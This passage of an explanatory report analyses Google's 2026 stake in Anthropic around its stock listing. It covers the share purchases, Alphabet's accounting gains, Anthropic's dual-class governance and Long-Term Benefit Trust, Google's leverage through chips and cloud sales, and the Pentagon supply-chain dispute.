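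The threshold is probably the 14.99% limit on Google's ownership, and Google stayed well below it. Anthropic apparently issued no rollover note, because the shares it sold in the placement account for the entire $26.0 billion.

The purchase was an early payment of some of the conditional money Google had promised in April 2026. Zinner found that it reduced the amount still to come from $20 billion to $10 billion. Google has therefore paid about $30 billion of the $40 billion it promised in April.

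By paying early, Google gave up the right to keep this $10 billion if Anthropic missed its targets. In return it got a large block of shares in an offering that attracted strong demand. By the close on 20 November, the new shares were worth about $700 million more than Google had paid. Anthropic no longer had to meet any conditions to receive this part of the money, though it was not short of cash.

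### A stake of 13.4%

The filing of 17 November projected that Google would own 13.7% of Anthropic after the listing. The final prospectus gave 13.4%, or 1.77 billion shares, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The stake shrank because Google's money bought fewer shares at the higher price and because Anthropic sold more shares to the public than it had planned. The underwriters' extra shares then diluted the stake to between 13.2% and 13.3%. Without the November purchase, Google would have owned about 12.6% before those extra shares.

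Lichtenberg valued Google's holding at about $147 billion at the offer price. At the $88.91 close, it was worth about $157 billion. Multiplying 13.4% by the $1.5 trillion valuation gives $201 billion, which is far too high because the percentage refers to issued shares, while the valuation also includes shares Anthropic has yet to issue.

Google had invested about $23 billion before the listing. This fits the evidence that it paid Anthropic $20 billion in the first half of 2026, since its investments up to March 2025 came to a little over $3 billion. The November purchase brought its total to about $33 billion, and at the offer price its stake was worth about $114 billion more than that.

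That figure is an unrealized gain, a rise in the value of an investment that has not been sold. Google's lack of votes should not reduce the price much, because Class N shares generally become ordinary voting shares when sold to an unrelated buyer. The size of the holding is a bigger obstacle. Google owns more than one and a half times as many shares as the public bought in the offering, so selling them quickly would probably push the price down.

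### How Alphabet values private shares

Before the listing, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had no market price for its Anthropic shares. US accounting rules allow a company to record such shares at the price it paid and change their value only when it has certain kinds of evidence. Alphabet has long used this method for most of its private holdings.

Under these rules, Alphabet can raise the value when it sees an orderly sale of the same or similar shares, usually in a new funding round. It must lower the value if such a sale is at a lower price, or if there are clear signs that the investment has lost value. Each change counts towards Alphabet's quarterly profit or loss, even though it has neither received nor paid any cash.

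Suppose Alphabet buys shares in a startup for $100 million. The startup triples its sales over the next year, but nobody buys or sells its shares, so Alphabet still records them at $100 million. The startup then sells similar shares to a new investor at two and a half times the price Alphabet paid. Alphabet raises the recorded value of its shares to $250 million and reports the entire $150 million gain in that quarter.

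Amazon, for example, recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. It told Fortune that it had raised the value of its holding because of Anthropic's February funding round and because some of its convertible notes had converted into preferred shares.

The method can leave recorded values far out of date when a company is growing as quickly as Anthropic. After a listing, the owner values its shares at the market price at the end of each quarter, so large moves in the share price affect its reported profit.

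### Alphabet's gains in 2026

Alphabet recorded its private holdings at about $124.3 billion on 30 June 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that 董 summarised in Chinese. Someone familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Anthropic made up most of this amount. The Chinese article's headline overstates the Anthropic stake by valuing it at the full $124.3 billion.

Google owned about 1.65 billion Anthropic shares before its November purchase. If it already had them all in June, they were worth roughly $97 billion at the May funding round's price of $58.90 a share, or about 78% of Alphabet's private holdings.

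董 also reports an unrealized gain of about $77 billion on private holdings in the second quarter. This is more likely to be the total gain since Alphabet bought them, because they cost $47.6 billion, and subtracting that from $124.3 billion leaves $76.7 billion. Fortune gives almost the same figure, $77.1 billion, for the amount added to net income after tax in the quarter. That came from a $99 billion gain on all the shares Alphabet owned, both private and listed.

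Alphabet did not say how much of the $99 billion came from Anthropic. Google probably held just under 1.5 billion Anthropic shares before the May round, which raised their price from roughly $25 to $58.90. If so, Anthropic contributed about $50 billion, or half of the total. Much of the rest probably came from SpaceX, which listed its shares in June.

| Quarter of 2026 | Alphabet's gain or loss on shares it owns | Main companies involved |
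|---|---|---|
| First | gain of $36.9 billion | Anthropic and SpaceX |
| Second | gain of $99 billion | Anthropic and SpaceX |
| Third | loss of $8.66 billion | SpaceX |

Molla reports in *Google's business did great — its investments in other businesses did even better* that the first-quarter gain was more than three times that of a year earlier. In the second quarter, investment gains accounted for $6.26 of Alphabet's $9.11 in earnings per share.

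In the third quarter, by contrast, Alphabet's net income fell 24%, largely because of the loss on investments, although Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reported that operating income, the profit from Alphabet's own business, rose 30% to $40.6 billion. Ehsan (2026), in *Alphabet’s SpaceX Bet Wiped 55 Cents Off Its Earnings*, wrote that Alphabet's finance chief had to name SpaceX as the cause because the company had not done so in its filing.

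After tax, the whole $8.66 billion is roughly equal to a loss of 55 cents a share, so Alphabet probably recorded little or no gain on Anthropic in the third quarter. The accounting method would produce this result, because Anthropic completed no funding round between May and November. Amazon also still valued its Anthropic preferred shares close to the May price at the end of September.

This is hard to reconcile with Lichtenberg's statement that Alphabet had reported an unrealized gain of $117 billion on its private stake. Lichtenberg did not give a date or period for the figure. If it is the total gain at the end of September, Alphabet must have added about $40 billion to its private holdings over the summer, and Ehsan's account makes that unlikely.

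If Alphabet did leave the shares at the May price, most of the effect of the listing will appear in its fourth-quarter results. At $88.91 a share, the gain would be about $50 billion before tax. The amount depends on the share price on 31 December, and each $10 change in that price changes the value of Google's holding by almost $18 billion.

### What $1 billion from January 2025 became

Neither company has published the valuation at which Google made the investment reported in January 2025. A reasonable assumption is $61.5 billion, the post-money valuation of the Lightspeed round that closed that March. At that valuation, $1 billion would have bought about 1.63% of Anthropic.

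Later share sales would have diluted this stake. In September 2025, for example, new investors put in $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, so the older shareholders kept 170/183 of the company, or about 93%. Google's 1.63% would have become 1.51%. The same calculation applies to the later rounds and to the listing, in which Anthropic sold about $118 billion of new shares to the public and its partners.

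| Date | New money | Valuation afterwards | What remains of the 1.63% | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 1.63% | $1.0 billion |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 1.51% | $2.8 billion |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 1.39% | $5.3 billion |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 1.30% | $12.5 billion |
| November 2026 | about $118 billion | about $1.5 trillion | 1.20% | $17.9 billion |

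On these assumptions, the $1 billion was worth roughly $18 billion at the offer price and about $19 billion at the close on 20 November. The fully diluted valuation is the right one to use because the $965 billion valuation in May also included shares that Anthropic had not yet issued.

The true figure is probably somewhat lower. The calculation assumes that Anthropic issued new shares only in the funding rounds and the listing, but Anthropic also gives shares to staff, and some of its convertible notes have turned into shares. Any of these shares that the earlier valuations did not already include would have further diluted the stake from Google's 2025 investment. Google's own $10 billion purchase in spring 2026 would also have diluted it. If Anthropic issued the shares for that purchase before the May round, they would lower the estimate by almost $500 million.

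The terms of Amazon's convertible notes provide another check on the result. According to Technopolis News, Amazon can convert its 2023 and 2024 notes into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on when it bought the notes. The higher price presumably applies to the 2024 notes, so it is the closest published guide to the share price in January 2025. At $5.05, Google's $1 billion would have bought about 198 million shares, worth $16.4 billion at the offer price.

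Google's return could also have been much higher if the $1 billion was a late payment under its 2023 agreement, because Google may then have bought shares at an older, lower price. At $2.09 a share, it would have bought about 478 million shares, worth almost $40 billion when Anthropic listed. This is less likely to be true of the whole amount, given the evidence that at least part of the money was new.

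The $10 billion that Google invested in spring 2026 at the February price was worth about $33 billion at the listing. The gain of about $23 billion was larger than the $17 billion gain on the 2025 investment, but it took ten times as much money.

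## How much influence Google has without votes

Google owns more than an eighth of Anthropic but has no part in choosing its directors. Any influence it has must come from the chips it supplies, the customers it brings and the money it has yet to pay.

### Who chooses the directors

Anthropic set up five classes of common stock for its listing, and the public could buy only Class A (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

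| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the public, the co-founders and other investors | one per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | yes |
| N | mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | none, except where the law requires them | same as Class A |
| F | a company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | none |
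| T | the Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | elects a majority of the board | none |
| E | employees other than the co-founders | only on certain limited matters | none |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Its Class T stock originally let it elect a gradually increasing number of Anthropic's directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It can now elect a majority of the board. In October 2026 it had four trustees and an empty seat. The trustees were Neil Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thought the Trust looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than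 for AI safety.

Shareholders elect the remaining directors in the general vote, which the founders can win with their Class F share alone. On a board of nine, for example, the Trust would choose at least five directors and the founders could choose the other four. Anthropic told investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, and Google has even less say than they do. The seven founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, so together they have almost as many shares as Google.

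Google would not gain the deciding vote if the founders disagreed. When most of them can't agree, their Class F share's votes split in the same way as the public's Class A votes, and Class N shares aren't counted. The Class F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Class A holders would then control general votes, while the Trust would keep its power over the board. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, so the main check on the Trust comes from inside the company.

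### What Google can decide as a shareholder

Google can vote in a few cases where the law requires it. Delaware law generally gives a class of shareholders a vote on charter changes that would harm that class in particular. Google and Amazon probably own most of the Class N stock, so together they could block a charter change that harmed Class N holders in this way. They could not use this right to stop Anthropic from releasing a model or signing a contract.

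Google can also sell its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, who would generally get votes that Google never had. About 13.2 billion shares existed after the listing, and at least 4.7 billion of them appear to be Class N. On those figures, a buyer of all Google's shares would have about 9% of the general vote. The buyer would be an important shareholder, but the founders would keep their 50.1%.

Zinner found in the October filing that Google can waive the 14.99% limit on its ownership, which makes the limit weaker than it appeared when Anthropic's court filings disclosed a cap in 2025. Amazon can also waive its 12% cap, but Lichtenberg reported that it chose not to for the listing. If Google waived its limit, it could receive more Class N shares for its financing. Even if Google bought voting shares on the stock market, the founders could outvote it.

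A limit that the investor can lift protects Anthropic less than a fixed one would. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) argued that large technology companies keep their stakes below the level of control only because anything more would "raise red flags". That probably explains part of Google's restraint, since regulators in two countries had examined its stake. But Anthropic had its own reason to prefer investors without votes, because it wanted to avoid domination by one technology company.

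### Chips, customers and unpaid money

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that informal influence was a risk. It wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" and called the resulting conflicts "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, told Axios that the stakes created "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Companies preparing to go public have a legal incentive to disclose anything that might go wrong, so the warning is good evidence that the conflict exists but not that Google has exploited it.

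Google's strongest influence over Anthropic comes from supplying it with computing power. Anthropic warned that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). They could also put other customers first, including Anthropic's competitors in which they have invested. Without breaking its contract, Google could keep its newest chips for Gemini or charge a high price for extra capacity. A delay of a few months might matter a great deal to a company short of computing power.

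There is some evidence that this is already happening. Anthropic has had difficulty getting enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly see it as a competitor, according to Сизов (2026), in *Хмарні партнерства Anthropic стають ще складнішими через конкуренцію*, a Ukrainian summary of a Wall Street Journal report on a leaked draft of the filing. But the shortage could have arisen because Anthropic's demand grew faster than almost anyone had planned for. Google also agreed in 2026 to supply far more computing than before, which is hard to explain if it wanted to deprive a competitor of capacity.

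Sales are another route to influence. Many customers buy Claude through an existing account with a cloud company, which bills them, takes a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These cloud marketplaces brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to EconoTimes. In the first nine months of 2026 they accounted for about 44%, compared with 48% in the same period of 2025.

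On revenue of about $33 billion, that 44% comes to nearly $15 billion in nine months. This is the total for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Google's share is not broken out in the published figures. Lichtenberg cited a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's fees to these partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, so they came to at least a sixth of its revenue. Anthropic told investors that the marketplaces give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". Google sells Gemini to many of the same businesses and could use that knowledge to undercut Claude.

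The money Google has not yet paid gives it much less power. According to Zinner's account of the filing, Anthropic can request the conditional financing until December 2030, but Google can defer the part tied to revenue targets. Alphabet's own description was unclear on this point. Anthropic said it had historically exceeded those targets. Only about $10 billion of the commitment remains, less than a tenth of what Anthropic raised in the listing. A threat to withhold this money would have been serious in January 2025, when Anthropic was spending far more than it earned, but it would not be now.

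### Why Google might not use its position

Anthropic also uses chips made by Amazon and Nvidia, which, like Google, are shareholders, and it spent years building the software that divides its work among its suppliers. It can't move all its work at once, but it can send new work elsewhere if Google treats it badly. Google has no director on Anthropic's board who could learn of such a plan there.

This protection has limits. Amazon and Microsoft also invest in Anthropic, sell its models and develop competing ones, so Anthropic may only be replacing one conflict of interest with another. Anthropic also rents computing from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which Google partly owns. Zinner put the cost at $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives.

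Anthropic is trying to reduce its dependence through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Outside companies find the land and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the machines. The rent Forlini reported matches that of the TPUs Anthropic leases through Broadcom, so the programme makes Anthropic more independent of Google's data centres than of Google's chips. According to Сизов, Anthropic also worries that the operators have a "limited history of work" and might be less reliable than the large cloud companies.

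Google also has a lot to lose, since a 10% fall in Anthropic's shares from their closing price on 20 November would have cost it almost $16 billion on paper. It also earns money from computing and marketplace fees. If a business drops Gemini and buys Claude through Google Cloud, Google keeps part of the sale, but it gets little beyond its share of any profit if the business buys through Amazon. Google therefore has more reason to steer Claude's customers towards its own cloud than to make Claude worse.

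That would still be influence, and it could cost Anthropic money, but it would be ordinary commercial pressure, the kind any large supplier or retailer can apply. In 2024, the CMA found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google on commercial policy. Nobody has published a comparable review of the companies' documents since the 2026 agreements. Anthropic now has more to lose from a quarrel with Google, but also more money to withstand one.

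### Whether commercial dependence weakens safety

Google's money and contracts could erode Anthropic's founding commitment to safety even if nobody at Google asks for a change.

If Anthropic's tests suggested that a new model was dangerous and it delayed the release by six months, it would still owe Google about $8 billion for that period, at the average rate of its minimum payments. It would also owe Amazon and others, and some of its customers would move to Gemini or ChatGPT. Managers who knew this might be tempted to read the test results more generously. Google's interest in a higher share price would not counter that temptation. Shareholders can expect to benefit from a release whenever the expected profit is greater than their expected loss, even though much of the harm could fall on other people.

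Anthropic could afford such a delay now because of the money from the listing. The temptation will be greater later in the decade if revenue has not kept up with its much larger computing bills.

Anthropic has already relaxed some of the safety promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for handling increasingly capable models. It recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, according to the newsletter article *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead." GovAI, a research organisation, largely accepted this reasoning and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protections, but warned about the effect on other companies that had copied the policy.

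Kaplan blamed competition, which Anthropic would face even if Google had never invested. Google adds to that competition mainly by developing Gemini. Its investment may have eased the pressure on Anthropic, since a company with plenty of cash can turn down some business. The computing contracts add pressure, because Anthropic has to pay for them however cautious it wants to be. Outsiders cannot separate these effects.

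The Trust is meant to protect the mission when profit and safety conflict, but such arrangements have little track record. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, only three companies have given guardians of a mission the power to override investors in a for-profit business (Fortune, 2026). One arrangement failed, another had already broken down once, and the third was at Anthropic, which was about to go public.

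Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the Ben & Jerry's case has little bearing on Google. Ben & Jerry's accused its parent at the time, Unilever, of dismissing the ice cream company's chief executive for supporting its political activism. Google has no power to dismiss anyone at Anthropic. If the Trust fails, it will more likely be because the trustees don't want to confront the founders, or because the board decides that Anthropic would lose too much by being cautious.

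### The Pentagon dispute

In 2026 Anthropic had to choose between a large customer and limits it had set on its models. Google was Anthropic's investor, its supplier and a competitor for the same work, so the dispute is some evidence of how their relationship works under strain.

In July 2025 the Pentagon hired Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI tools for national security (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Claude became deeply embedded in military systems. In later negotiations, Anthropic insisted on terms barring the Pentagon from using its models for mass surveillance of US citizens or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon replied that it had to be able to use the software for "all lawful purposes" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic refused, and in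 late February 2026 the Pentagon designated it a "supply-chain risk", a label more typical of companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

The label also threatened Anthropic's business outside the military. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the government told military contractors they could not do even unrelated business with Anthropic. Google was a contractor, so a strict reading could have cut Anthropic off from TPUs and from its customers on Google Cloud. Dario Amodei argued for a narrower reading, saying the official notice covered only the use of Claude as a "direct part of" military contracts (Fortune, 2026).

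Google, as a supplier, accepted the narrow reading. A spokesperson told CNBC that Google understood it could still work with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence, and that Claude would remain available on Google Cloud, according to MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft To Continue Work With Blacklisted Anthropic On Non-Defense Projects*. The Decoder noted that Google, Amazon and Microsoft gave these assurances through spokespeople and that none had issued a public statement. Google's position helped Anthropic a lot, but it also protected Google's sales.

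Google went ahead with its $10 billion share purchase, signing that agreement and the computing contract in March, after the Pentagon had announced the designation. Evidently, Google either never made the money conditional on Anthropic giving in or dropped that condition. Neither company has disclosed what their executives said to each other about the dispute.

Some of Google's employees supported Anthropic more openly. Within hours of Anthropic suing the Pentagon and other agencies on 9 March, more than 30 people from Google and OpenAI filed a friend-of-the-court brief on its side. They included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). The employees warned that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*).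 Both accounts attribute the brief to employees rather than to Google, and Dean's seniority does not make it company policy.

As a contractor, Google accepted terms that Anthropic had rejected. *Google expands Pentagon’s access to its AI after Anthropic’s refusal* reports that by the end of April, Google had given the Pentagon access to its AI on classified networks for essentially all lawful uses. Google and Anthropic had announced the new investment days earlier. In June the Pentagon was testing models from Google, OpenAI and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned over the contracts and said the company's management had "lost its moral compass".

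On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin blocked the measures against unrelated business but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, which Anthropic had to challenge in a federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, reported a defeat, probably in that second case. By then the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models, according to Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering.

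The dispute is evidence against the strongest claims about Google's influence. Anthropic depended on Google and was negotiating for its money and chips, but still made the expensive decision to keep its limits on safety grounds. Google, by contrast, was willing to accept the Pentagon's terms for its own models. Google also did not use the designation as a reason to abandon Anthropic, a competitor.

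But Google had little to gain by making Anthropic yield. Anthropic's refusal opened up military work for Google, and most of Claude's sales were to businesses that the dispute hardly affected. A harder test of Google's influence would be a decision that cost Google a lot of money, such as a long delay to Anthropic's best model. If that made Anthropic's shares fall by a quarter, Google would lose almost $40 billion on its stake and have a strong reason to object, and Anthropic would still need Google's chips.
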